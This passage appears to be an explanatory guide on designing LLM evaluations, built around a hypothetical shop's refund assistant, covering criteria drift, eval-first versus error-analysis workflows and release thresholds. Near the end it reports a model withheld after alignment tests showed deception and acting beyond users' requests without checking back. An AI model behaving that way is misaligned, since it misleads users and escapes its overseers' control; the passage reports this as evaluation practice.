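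Lay users cared more about how an answer was presented, and asked for bullet points, plain language and food they could afford. The models' criteria mostly restated the request, and those generated after the models were given the answers described what the answers already contained. One model's criterion required multiplying both sides of an equation by four, a step taken from an answer. If that step had been wrong, the criterion would have rewarded the mistake.

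The models' criteria sometimes contradicted the experts' too. Given the answers, a model generated a criterion requiring an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after one step so that the student could try the next, while a model's criterion required all the remaining steps.

Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts are best suited to setting criteria before anyone sees outputs, and to looking for errors and omissions afterwards if the budget allows. Lay users can contribute while they try the product, when they notice what confuses them. Models can check that the criteria cover everything in the prompt and help people word them more precisely, preferably without seeing outputs. For the shop, that would mean asking the returns manager what the policy requires and asking customers whether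 they understood the reply.

This division seems sensible, but the researchers did not test whether it produces better evals. The study was small and used models from 2024 with minimal instructions. Current models might write less generic criteria.

### Learning or narrowing

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether the changes they saw were genuine drift or a form of overfitting, in which people fit their criteria to the answers in front of them. The dietitian who ruled out two more diets seems to have learned something, because the new criterion would improve the advice whichever model wrote it. Other additions are harder to judge. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say "right away" whether a product is ideal. That may be a good rule the dietitian hadn't thought of before, or the dietitian may just have liked that answer.

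All the groups tended to converge on features they could see in the answers, such as headings and worked examples. The researchers suggest that people who see the same evidence revise their views in the same direction. Agreement among graders who have read the same outputs may therefore be weaker evidence of customers' needs than it appears.

The study can't show whether reading answers helped people learn what they wanted or narrowed what they thought about. Everyone wrote criteria before reading answers, and no group had extra time to think without seeing them, so some of the additions might have occurred to people anyway. The fall in the dietitians' criteria about follow-up questions, from 2.6 to 0.6, could mean that they stopped thinking about such questions or that they had already written what they wanted. Among the maths teachers, criteria about asking the student questions rose from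 0.8 to 1.6.

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a study at IBM, provides better evidence of narrowing. In it, 15 practitioners wrote criteria for LLM judges and revised them until satisfied. Their tasks were to evaluate summaries of an article, emails about an office party, and answers to questions about company policy. When participants graded outputs one at a time, the most common revision, at 37% of changes, was to make a definition more specific. Many of the criteria became so specific that they worked only for the example being graded. One required a summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date, so it could not be used to grade summaries of other articles.

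The design encouraged this, because each task contained several outputs for a single article or request. Participants were also trying to get the judge to agree with them, so a more specific criterion doesn't always mean they had changed their minds about what was good. The researchers recommend showing people more varied examples.

Some participants also changed their expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. One said the judge had been "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". That participant may have learned something, but people can also abandon a correct verdict because the explanation against it is fluent. Either way, if the returns manager revises labels to match the judge, their measured agreement will rise even though the judge is no better.

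The risk of narrowing is the strongest reason to write something down before looking at outputs. Suppose the manager's first notes include "Ask whether the broken kettle hurt anyone." The assistant doesn't ask this in any of the next 50 replies, and the manager, busy correcting amounts and dates, doesn't notice. It is easier to spot an assistant's errors in a transcript than its omissions. If the manager has kept the early notes, someone can compare them with the final criteria and ask why the question about injuries is missing. Without them, the omission may go unnoticed until a customer is hurt.

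A team can also test a new criterion on outputs that did not inspire it. If the criterion "says right away whether the product is ideal" also separates good answers from bad when a different model answers different questions, it is probably more than a reaction to one well-organised reply.

### A privacy rule, a tone and a joke

How much a person can state in advance depends on the criterion. Suppose privacy law forbids the shop to reveal one customer's order to another. The product manager can write that rule down before anyone has built the assistant, and no output should change it. Outputs can still reveal new ways to break the rule. When someone asks about a sister's kettle, the assistant might reply, "I can't discuss her order, but she'll receive her refund on Friday." The manager may not have imagined that a refusal could leak information, and should add this case to the eval. But while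 the EvalGen users could relax their standard for proper nouns, the manager can't decide that only most replies must protect customers' privacy.

Knowing the rule doesn't guarantee a good grader either. In EvalGen's test on medical calls, the task banned personal information from the start. Personal information was still a common fault in the outputs, and the three graders together caught only a third of the bad outputs.

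Tone is harder to specify. The returns manager can say in advance that a refusal should be kind and must not blame the customer, but other people may understand "kind" differently. At IBM, some participants thought an inclusive email should mention every holiday, while others thought it should mention no particular culture. Either real examples or a conversation would have exposed that disagreement quickly.

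Reading many replies can also distort a person's sense of tone. After seeing "I'm so sorry to hear that" 30 times in an afternoon, the manager may decide that it sounds false and forbid it. But each customer sees the phrase only once, so the manager has noticed a habit of the assistant's that may not bother customers.

Criteria for humour and entertainment are harder still to state in advance. Google's NotebookLM can turn a user's documents into a podcast in which two artificial hosts discuss them. In Latent Space's *How NotebookLM Was Made* (October 2024), its product lead, Raiza Martin, and an engineer, Usama Bin Shafqat, said the team knew from the start that the podcasts had to be entertaining, but found this much harder to quantify than success at coding or maths.

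The team therefore spent a lot of time listening before it began formal evals. Members compared versions side by side and threw out what they didn't enjoy, since they thought they could tell an episode was dull without outside raters. They noticed that hosts who agree too much are boring, and that a story holds attention better when the hosts don't reveal everything at once. They also decided that the hosts shouldn't give their names. Later, they divided "entertaining" into several factors for raters to score on a scale. The team could state other requirements, such as not making things up, without listening first.

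The team had found humour to be "super contextual", so it did not ask the model for jokes. When one listener uploaded a spoof paper made up of the word "chicken", the hosts earnestly called it dense and baffling, which the team found delightful. A criterion such as "contains at least two jokes" would not have produced that episode, and the episode might not have met it.

The interview took place within weeks of a successful launch, and teams that trusted their taste and failed are less likely to appear on podcasts. The criteria the team formed by listening may also apply only to the one format it offered. Martin and Shafqat said quality was easier to judge because every episode had to follow the same structure, and that the team would have to work out again how to measure it if they added new formats or user controls.

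## Whether to write the evals before the feature

The shop can forbid privacy leaks before it has an assistant, but NotebookLM's team had to listen to podcasts before it could say what made them entertaining. Most features have both kinds of criteria, and practitioners disagree about how much to write down before building. Some recommend writing the evals first, while others would build a rough version and study its errors. A few successful products began with little more than their makers' judgement.

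### Evals first

Anthropic recommends *eval-driven development*, in which a team writes evals for a planned capability before the agent can pass them, then improves the agent until it does. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, Yan compares this to test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before writing the code that must pass it. Yan adds that machine-learning teams have worked this way for decades, building their models against validation and test sets.

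Writing an eval task before the feature shows whether the requirements are clear enough to build from. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about unusual cases. For example, a customer buys a set of two mugs for $30 and finds one broken. The shop's policy is to refund the full price of a damaged item, which here could mean $15 or $30. Whoever writes the task has to enter one amount as the required refund, so they ask the returns manager which is right before anyone builds the feature.

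Anthropic also warns that evals get harder to write the longer a team waits, because the team ends up working out its criteria from a live system. If the assistant has been refunding $30 for a year, nobody may remember whether that amount was the shop's policy or just the model's output.

Writing evals first also helps with features that current models can't yet support. Anthropic often builds features that work only "well enough" today, as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. An eval with a low pass rate records what the team is betting on. For example, the shop might want its assistant to judge damage from customers' photos. If the current model gets 12 of 40 photos right, the team can leave the feature switched off and rerun the tasks whenever a new model comes out. When a model gets 37 right, the feature is probably worth finishing.

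Liang goes further and argues that a feature should start from "acceptance contracts" instead of a prompt. A contract states what the system must and must not do, how the team will measure it, and who is responsible for the remaining risk. For an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy, one contract requires an approved source for every statement about eligibility. Another requires that fewer questions reach the help desk without a rise in complaints.

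Liang calls the working cycle "red-train-green". The team writes tests that the current system fails (red), changes the prompt, documents, tools or model (train), and releases the system once it meets every requirement with enough statistical confidence (green). Failures in live use then become permanent tests. Liang acknowledges that this takes people a lot of time, and that a contract can contain incomplete requirements or reward the wrong thing.

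These methods often start later than their names suggest. Anthropic recommends drawing the first tasks from real failures, which requires something that has already run. Its 2026 workshop, *Eval-driven agent development*, starts with an unreliable agent, and participants write ten test cases for it. Yan wants success criteria before development, but the same essay's account of evals begins with examining inputs, outputs and users' behaviour.

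### Errors first

Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" in *Should I practice eval-driven development?* They argue that a language model, unlike ordinary software, can fail in endless ways that nobody can anticipate. A team that tries to guess these failures may get stuck on what to evaluate, then work on metrics that don't affect quality. They make an exception for constraints where success is easy to define, such as "never mention competitors".

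Husain had seen a version of this problem the year before. *Evals* (Hamel's Blog, 2024) records an advice session with the developer of a text-message service for people who look after relatives. Husain concluded that the developer had started with metrics before looking at data.

Most teams can foresee some failures, though no team can foresee them all. Anyone who has handled returns would expect an assistant to get some refund amounts wrong. How much work a bad guess wastes depends on the kind of grader. A code check for duplicate refunds might take an hour to write, so little is lost if duplicates never occur. According to Husain and Shankar, an LLM judge needs weekly maintenance and coordination between developers, product managers and experts, on top of its labelled examples. Their objection is therefore much stronger for judges than for code checks.

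Their alternative is error analysis, which Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call the most important activity in evals. It has four steps:

1. The team collects about 100 varied transcripts. If it has no users yet, it can write realistic requests and run them through a prototype.
2. Someone who knows the field reads the transcripts and writes a short note on what went wrong in each. At first it is enough to note the earliest failure, because one mistake often causes the next.
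3. The team sorts the notes into kinds of failure, perhaps with a language model's help, and counts each kind.
4. The reading continues until new transcripts stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing ones.

Whoever reads the transcripts should record anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't to blame, and look for causes later. Husain and Shankar advise people to annotate at least 30 transcripts before asking a coding agent to suggest failures, since its suggestions can bias them.

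The shop's returns manager might produce this list from 100 transcripts of a prototype.

| Example of a note | Kind of failure | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| "Quotes the 60-day limit we dropped last year" | Uses an outdated policy | 14 |
| "Asks for the order number twice" | Repeats a question | 11 |
| "Says the refund is on its way, but there isn't one" | Announces a refund it didn't make | 6 |
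| "Offers a dearer kettle" | Tries to sell something | 3 |
| "Answers a Spanish message in English" | Uses the wrong language | 1 |
| "Suggests gluing the mug" | Gives repair advice | 1 |

The team should consider harm as well as counts when setting priorities. Six imaginary refunds probably matter more than 11 repeated questions. Few of these failures need an LLM judge. Husain and Shankar recommend fixing obvious gaps first and saving automated graders for failures that persist. The shop can remove the old policy from the documents, tell the assistant not to repeat questions, and have code compare announced refunds with the payment records. A judge that detects selling is worth building only if the assistant keeps selling after the prompt tells it not to.

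The list also gives a rough idea of when to stop reading. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next transcript will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of transcripts read. Here that is 2/100, so the team can expect about one new kind in the next 50 transcripts. The estimate assumes a random sample and doesn't measure how serious a new failure would be.

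Husain and Shankar expect evaluation to take 60–80% of development time, or 24 to 32 days of a 40-day project, with most of it going into understanding failures and less into automated checks. The estimate dates back to at least July 2025, when Simon Willison quoted it on his weblog in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025). Coding agents have since made the work easier. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that chooses which transcripts to read next and updates the list of failures as a person writes notes. A product manager should still plan for a lot of reading, but 60–80% may now be too high for many projects.

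Andrew Ng, who teaches a course on building AI agents, doesn't recommend defining metrics first, even though he writes in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1* that "Before analyzing errors, we first have to decide what is an error." The returns manager needs some idea of the right amount before calling a $30 refund for one broken mug a mistake, but can have that idea without having written an eval.

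Ng's example is an agent that enters invoices into a database. It might misread the due date, confuse the payer's address with the biller's, or get the currency wrong. Ng finds it more effective to build a prototype quickly, read a handful of outputs, and then measure whatever causes the most concern. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* describes a similar approach to error analysis, which starts with one or a few transcripts and becomes more rigorous as the system matures.

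### Husain's test of an eval-building plugin

In September 2026, Husain tried a new Anthropic plugin that helps Claude Code users build evals, check graders and improve an application's score. Husain and Isaac Flath used it on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant (Husain, 2026, *Claude’s new auto eval tool*).

Claude first listed several possible failures and asked them to choose one to turn into an eval. They accepted its recommendation, a failure involving the rules for transferring calls, without knowing whether it was real or worth the effort. Claude then asked them to check labels by reading long conversations in a text file and reporting corrections in a separate chat. Later it showed them only the total for each label and asked whether they would have scored any case differently. The resulting grader combined four checks into one pass-or-fail score. Husain would have preferred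 to test one failure at a time, or at least to separate the three checks that code could do from the one that needed an LLM judge.

Husain concluded, "I'd hold off for now." But he was impressed by how many problems the plugin found, including some with formatting and transfers to staff. He had not seen another tool find problems as well in a single pass. The plugin's author welcomed the criticism and said he would update the plugin.

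Husain has a competing product, *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026), a free set of instructions for coding agents that directs most users to either error analysis or an audit of their existing evals. His review also covers only one session with one set of conversations, and it doesn't report how often the leasing assistant broke the call-transfer rules, so Claude's recommendation may have been good.

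The first complaint is still useful because it separates writing evals before the feature from choosing an eval before a person has read the outputs, which people often treat as the same thing. The leasing assistant already existed, so the complaint is an example of the second, which can happen even with a product that has been running for years.

### Informal judgement first

Claude Code has always had some evals, though they played a small part at first. LangWatch's *Are evals dead?* reports that people who say a good team can do without evals use Claude Code as their main example, claiming it has none.

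In *Claude Code*, an early Latent Space interview, lead engineer Boris Cherny said the team had tried building a searchable index of each project to help Claude Code find relevant code. It then settled on letting the agent search the files itself, as many times as it needed. Cherny said this worked better "by a lot". When the hosts asked which benchmark had shown that, he said the team had some internal benchmarks but had relied on "mostly vibes". Searching the files directly also meant the team didn't have to keep an index secure and up to date. For some problems, Cherny had stopped writing long design documents and instead asked Claude Code for three prototypes, which he tried himself.

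According to Anthropic's guide, the Claude Code team first improved the product using feedback from employees and outside users. It then added evals for narrow areas such as conciseness and file edits, and later for more complex faults such as over-engineering. By July 2026 it was working through users' complaints in order of priority and building evals for each. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) quotes product lead Cat Wu on two of these complaints. Users disliked being told to go to sleep, and they disliked Claude Code stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

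The team also keeps an eval set for its automated code reviewer. If a code change causes an incident, the team adds the change to the set, so that later versions of the reviewer have to catch it. The team runs the whole set on each new model before switching to it. Even so, Wu told Willison that the team isn't completely confident that a change to the prompt improves the results. New features still go to Anthropic's employees first, and must meet targets for active users and retention before release.

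Wu has also argued for writing evals earlier. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* introduces her as head of product for Claude Code and Cowork. *Evals*, a page in a wiki about podcast interviews, quotes her as saying that "even building 10 great evals is important" for showing a team its goal and its progress. She writes evals herself when a feature needs a clearer definition, such as memory, where the team has to decide what Claude should remember between sessions. Her approach is close to Anthropic's argument that writing tasks clarifies requirements.

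According to a summary on daily.dev, Anthropic released three changes over six weeks that made Claude Code worse, and its evals missed all three. The summary recommends writing the eval before the prompt, but also drawing evals from failures in live use. The second recommendation fits this case better, because the team already had evals but hadn't anticipated these faults.

The public argument in September 2025 was partly about which products to buy. *A/B testing can't keep up with AI* (Li and Goyal, 2025), published on the website of the eval company Braintrust, called evals the future of product experiments. Raindrop, another software company, replied that evals "just weren't enough", though it used them itself and many of its customers paid for eval tools. Normcore Tech's *Walking around the app* (2025) was more practical, advising teams that are serious about language-model features to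 test outputs from live use every day, and to add tests before release if they have the time and tools.

According to *Evals*, Husain and Shankar attribute Claude Code's success, much as Goyal does, to its developers also being expert users. The shop's engineers, by contrast, rarely need a refund from it. If they pretend to need one, they will probably write clear messages and know which details the assistant needs.

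The engineer and writer Chip Huyen asks instead whether an eval is the best use of people's time. In an example from *Evals*, two engineers could either spend several weeks raising accuracy from 80% to 82% or build a new feature. At the shop, turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth $40, so with 1,000 refund requests a week, two more points of accuracy would be worth $800 a week. If each engineer costs $4,000 a week and the work takes both of them four weeks, the shop would need 40 weeks to recover the $32,000. Huyen accepts informal checks when the stakes are low, users can recover from failures, and the team can see how the product behaves. Evals become essential when failures could be catastrophic at scale or are too varied to list by hand.

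A team can also add evals late, as Bolt did. According to Anthropic, Bolt's app-building agent was already widely used when the company started work on evals, and the company built its eval system in three months. The system runs the agent, analyses the code it produces, uses other agents to test the finished apps in a browser, and uses LLM judges to assess qualities such as following instructions. Bolt must have had plenty of real requests to learn from when it started, which a team that writes evals before the feature doesn't have. Anthropic doesn't report what problems the delay caused Bolt, or whether building the system earlier would have taken less time. Claude Code and Bolt both succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often teams fail because they waited.

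### Separating criteria, examples and graders

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "eval". O'Reilly observes that people use it for completely different things, and many take it to mean a language model that judges another model. An eval, as used here, has three parts, which a team can write at different times.

| Part | At the shop | What the team needs to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "The refund equals the price of the damaged item" | The shop's policy and aims, though outputs may reveal gaps |
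| Example | A customer's message, the order records and the correct refund | Real or invented requests and someone who can decide the right result |
| Code grader | A comparison with the payment record | A fixed rule and access to the record |
| LLM judge | Instructions for deciding whether a refusal is kind | A criterion, plus good and bad replies that a person has labelled |

A team can write all of the evals except the LLM judge before the assistant exists. It can draft the judge's instructions, but it needs outputs to test them on. Those outputs could come from a prototype or from staff's old replies, although a judge that catches mistakes in people's replies may miss the mistakes a model makes.

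Much of the dispute then disappears. Anthropic's claim that writing evals exposes unclear requirements is mainly about criteria and examples, whereas Husain and Shankar define eval-driven development as writing *evaluators*, or graders, before the feature. The shop could follow both pieces of advice by writing the two-mug task now and waiting to build a judge for kindness.

Husain and Shankar's more recent advice also allows for both kinds of work. In *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps*, Yang (2026) asked them to audit evals for preparing podcast episodes. They distinguished "top-down" evals, which are rules set in advance, from "bottom-up" evals, which are based on failures in the outputs. One of Yang's top-down rules required each takeaway to be 240–330 characters long. Husain and Shankar considered the top-down rules strong but found almost no bottom-up evals. They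 suggested comparing the AI's output with Yang's final edits for 10–20 past episodes.

But some disagreement remains. Evals-first advocates want the criteria in writing before anyone reads conversations, while Husain calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. He and Shankar warn that reviewers with a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it. For example, a support agent might pass refunds to staff exactly as the policy requires, and only someone reading the conversations would notice how much this frustrates customers. Short early notes, like the returns manager's question about injuries, are a reasonable compromise if reviewers put them away while reading.

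The two sides also disagree about features that don't work yet. Husain and Shankar's rule is to write evaluators for errors the team has discovered. A team could discover that a photo-checking prototype fails, but under this rule it would have little reason to build an eval for a feature it has no immediate plan to fix. Anthropic would build one to find out when a new model can do the job. Doing so is less risky for Anthropic than for the shop, which would be guessing at what the next models should be able to do. Wu told Willison that her team often meets with Anthropic's researchers to discuss this. Forty photo tasks would still take fairly little work, because code can check the answers and the team can reuse the tasks, but a judge for a feature that may never work is much harder to justify.

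### A banned phrase, a medical summary and a creative tool

The right order depends on the feature. Suppose the shop forbids its assistant to name competitors. Husain and Shankar make an exception for this kind of rule, and the team can write a code check before it writes the prompt. Informal testing would be unreliable, because if 1% of replies named a competitor, someone who read 50 would have only a 40% chance of seeing such a reply. Reading transcripts can still improve the rule. A customer may ask whether a rival's descaler is safe for the kettle, and the team has to decide whether the assistant may repeat the name. The assistant might also recommend "the big shop across town", which a search for names would miss.

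For a tool that summarises medical appointments, a doctor can state important criteria in advance, such as that the summary must include every allergy mentioned and must not change a dose. The team can build examples from past appointments if it has permission to use the records. Other faults may appear only in the outputs. For example, a summary might say that the patient denied chest pain when nobody had asked about it, and a check of drugs and doses would not detect that error.

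Errors-first development therefore makes sense here too, as long as the team finds the errors before patients can be harmed. Before the tool is in use, a doctor can read its summaries of past appointments. Husain and Shankar warn that invented medical data often lacks subtlety and unusual cases, so made-up appointments are a poor substitute for real ones. Where privacy rules keep developers from reading the records, Husain and Shankar suggest working with clinicians who are allowed to, and showing them the evidence for each claim so that they can correct mistakes as they work. Relying on the engineers' informal judgement would be the worst choice, since they may not recognise a dangerous omission.

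For a creative tool, people have to react to some outputs before most of the evals can be written. In a workshop, Anthropic (2026) teaches participants to score an agent that makes slide decks, and promises to turn "this looks bad" into a number they can improve. Somebody first has to look at a deck and find it bad. A few rules can still be written before the feature, such as that the file must open and no text may run off the slide.

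According to Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), Descript can now measure quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change, and it uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide further development. A new company has no user projects to build tests from, but if some of its staff edit videos for a living, it could start by saving the edits they reject and their reasons. These would be its first examples, and it could later use them to check a judge.

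### Evidence on the order of work

None of the sources for these three positions reports a controlled comparison of products built evals-first, errors-first or by informal judgement. Anthropic relies on its own experience and its customers' accounts. Husain and Shankar draw on work with more than 50 companies, which gives them a wide view of common mistakes but no comparison group of similar teams that worked in a different order. Studies of how people write criteria are relevant, but they stop before anyone builds and releases a product.

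Liang's June 2026 paper comes closest to such a comparison. It proposes, but does not run, a study comparing acceptance-test-driven development with two alternatives. In one, developers adjust prompts after informal inspection, and in the other, they build the system first and then test it on a fixed benchmark. Every team would build the same application with the same time, models and documents, and would produce a release after the same number of development cycles. The researchers would then test each release on cases the teams had never seen. The design doesn't include error analysis as a separate method, so even a clear result would leave Husain and Shankar's advice largely untested.

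Such a study would also be expensive because it would need many teams, each building only one product. Suppose 50% of teams reach an agreed standard with one method and 70% with the other. The formula for the shop's A/B test gives 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.2², or about 96 teams for each method. A finer measure, such as the number of hidden cases each product fails, would need fewer teams. But running more test cases on each product would not make up for having only two or three teams per method.

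## What a team should do with an eval result

Once a team has an eval score, it must decide what to do about it. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed their 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 17 of them had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the *results-actionability gap*.

The interviewees were six researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing specialists, at organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies. The paper lists no product managers among them, so product managers appear only in other people's accounts. The interviewees described ten practices.

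| Practice | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Checking outputs informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting users' feedback | 17 |
| Working with experts in the field | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning broad aims into qualities to evaluate | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Recording and sharing methods | 6 |
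| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |

They also described five challenges. Ten people had trouble agreeing on what an evaluation was for, 13 had trouble defining "good" and 13 had trouble choosing a method. Ten ran into technical limits or a shortage of staff. Difficulty acting on results was the most common challenge, and the only one earlier studies had not documented.

### A groundedness score of 0.5

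One interviewee, a researcher at a case-management software company, held a meeting to decide what the company's evals should measure. The designers, product managers and technical staff were talking about users' experience, while the AI engineers meant something else. Colleagues dismissed relevance as too hard to measure. They eventually chose groundedness, meaning whether the customer's own documents support an answer, because the product managers understood it best and people objected to it least.

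The team had found a measure that people could accept, but nobody had worked out what to use it for. When the researcher asked what the team would do if the groundedness score came out at 0.5, the developers avoided the question, and the best plan anyone offered was to watch for trends. Nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores.

Van der Maden and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The first is that findings can be ambiguous. A young Black woman who tested one team's chatbot found it patronising, which its developers had not noticed. They accepted that they had a problem, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the length of the replies, the chatbot's persona or the order of its questions.

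The second cause is that a product has many interacting parts, so even a precise score may not show which part is at fault. One interviewee's team had to build a separate set of tests to find a fault caused by a combination of six things. Another interviewee asked, "Which dials do I change?" Some teams gave up and rebuilt the whole system, while others released it with known faults.

The groundedness score has both problems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* describes a common version, which is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. In its example, an answer about aspirin makes four claims and scores 75% because the documents don't mention one of them, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. That claim is true, so the low score doesn't reflect a factual error. At the shop, a score of 0.5 could mean that the assistant invents promises,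 adds true facts from elsewhere, or receives the wrong policy document.

The team can test these explanations by giving the model the correct document by hand and running the same tasks again. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, retrieval is causing most of the errors, and rewriting the prompt would probably waste a week. If the score stays at 0.5, someone should read the unsupported claims and sort the true ones from the false.

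### Three remedies

The interview study proposes three ways to close the gap. One is to plan the response while designing the product. For each part of the system, the team members write down the most likely failure, how they would notice it, and what they could change. The shop's notes might look like this.

| Part | Likely failure | How the team would notice | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
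| Retrieval | Fetches last year's policy | Code checks the document's date | The document collection |
| Refund tool | Pays the wrong amount | Code checks the payment record | Let ordinary code calculate the amount |
| Reply | Promises something the policy doesn't | An LLM judge compares the two | The prompt |
| Transfer to staff | Happens too late | A person reads conversations that customers abandoned | The transfer rule |

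Another remedy is to record what the team learns, for example with a shared log and a weekly half-hour meeting, and to ask experts whether an output fails and why. The third is to change one thing at a time and note the date, the effect and whether the team kept the change.

The advice is sensible, but the study offers little evidence that it closes the gap. The researchers say they drew it from "successful teams", yet some of the same people serve as examples of both success and failure. They present an engineer working on a healthcare speech system as a good example of preparing the tools early, but that engineer also asked how to use results to inform decisions. They also present another interviewee's prompt records as a good example, although that person's team often threw everything out and started again.

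The study also relied on what people said they did, and it recruited them through professional networks, social media and conferences, which may have attracted people already interested in evaluation. It did not systematically compare small companies with large ones. The figure of 17 out of 19 shows that the problem was common in this group, but not how common it is in the industry.

### Whether teams should outgrow informal checks

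Earlier researchers treated manual testing as a burden, or as something teams do until they have better metrics. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, because a general-purpose model has to fit a particular setting, people may reasonably disagree about what a good answer is, and familiar metrics often don't show how to fix a problem.

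Some of their examples support this. When people tried one voice system while thinking aloud, it sometimes did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called this a bug, but one user was delighted and said it had done what they wanted. A designer of a creative-writing assistant kept a large spreadsheet of prompts and marked each out of ten. The marks still depended on the designer's judgment, which came partly from reading the lines aloud to hear whether they sounded like the character.

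Interviews can show that people rely on informal checks, but not that they have no alternative. Several interviewees were unhappy with their own methods, and most of those trying to make them more systematic had made less progress than they wanted. The argument for informal checks is stronger for finding problems than for measuring them. If the assistant mishandles 5% of requests, someone who tries ten has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Informal checks can't establish that the assistant meets a pass mark, but they can suggest what belongs in the eval, and they remain useful after release because customers keep doing things the eval doesn't cover.

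### Deciding the response in advance

Before anyone measured the score, the case-management team could have agreed what they would do if it was 0.5. People find it easier to set a limit before they have a disappointing score to explain away.

The shop's 90% pass mark compares an assistant that works alone with staff who handle every request. The shop has a third option, which is for staff to approve each of the assistant's decisions. Suppose each check costs $3 of staff time, because the approver has to look up the order and the policy. When the approver catches a mistake, handling the request from scratch costs the usual $4. If e is the share of requests the assistant gets wrong, the shop's average gain per request, compared with staff doing everything, is

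working alone: 4 − 40e

with approval: 1 − 4e

Using the assistant with approval is worthwhile if it is right more than 75% of the time. Letting it work unsupervised is better above 91.7%, a slightly higher threshold than if approval were not an option. The team can now write its rules for a random sample of 140 requests.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 135 correct | **Release:** the assistant pays refunds of up to $100 by itself |
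| 116 to 134 correct | **Human review:** staff approve every decision |
| One kind of request does much worse than the rest | **Limited release:** staff handle that kind |
| 115 or fewer correct | **Redesign:** customers don't use the assistant yet |
| Still 115 or fewer after two redesigns | **Cancellation:** the team stops work but keeps the tasks |
| Any trial reveals another customer's details | **No release** until ordinary code blocks the disclosure and the privacy tasks pass |

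The privacy rule overrides all the others. The cut-offs of 135 and 116 are the lowest results whose 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above 91.7% and 75%, respectively. A sample of 140 is too small to show that the feature meets the shop's limit on wrongly refused refunds, so staff should keep confirming refusals until the team has tested enough of them.

Human review works only if the reviewers notice mistakes. If they miss one in five, the gain with approval falls to 1 − 11.2e, and approval is never the best of the three options. The assistant would have to be right 91% of the time for approval to break even, and at that level the shop would do better to let it work alone. The team can measure how many mistakes the reviewers miss by adding some known ones to their queue.

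A team can also release a change in stages. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24–48 hours, and restoring the old one if results get worse. With 200 refund requests a day, a tenth of the shop's traffic over two days is only 40 requests. If the error rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, the team would expect four mistakes instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial would expose a refund tool that always fails, but to detect a smaller decline, the shop should wait for a set number of requests rather than hours.

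The cancellation rule is the hardest to follow because people have spent months on the product by then. The limit of two redesigns is arbitrary, and a product manager may have good reason to allow a third, such as a new model that handles the failed tasks much better. Writing down the reason makes it harder to extend a failing project indefinitely.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking back for directions.

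Those faults had appeared in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model scored poorly on these tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Greater independence makes both faults more serious, because there may be nobody watching when the model exceeds its instructions.

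The reports disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled the release or postponed it. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) calls the decision a delay. By November, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A product team should say whether it is cancelling or delaying a release, because a delayed model needs a list of faults to fix and a date for the next test.

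OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' unease, and afterwards promised to let behavioural problems block a release. Its decision on Astra is consistent with that promise. But outsiders can't tell from the statement that a model "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results.

Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The shop has a much smaller version of this problem. Its product manager may want to release the assistant on time, so someone else, such as the person responsible for customers' data, should be able to stop the release over a privacy failure.

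### Changing one thing at a time

If an eval result shows that a feature needs a redesign, the team still has to find a change that helps. In January 2026, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* reported that an apparently better prompt could make results worse. With Llama 3, a small model, a more general "improved" prompt reduced correct results from 20 to 18 out of 20 on extracting data from text, and from 14 to 12 out of 15 on answering questions from documents. On following instructions, correct results rose from 8 to 10 out of 15. Each change was only two cases, so chance could explain any of them.

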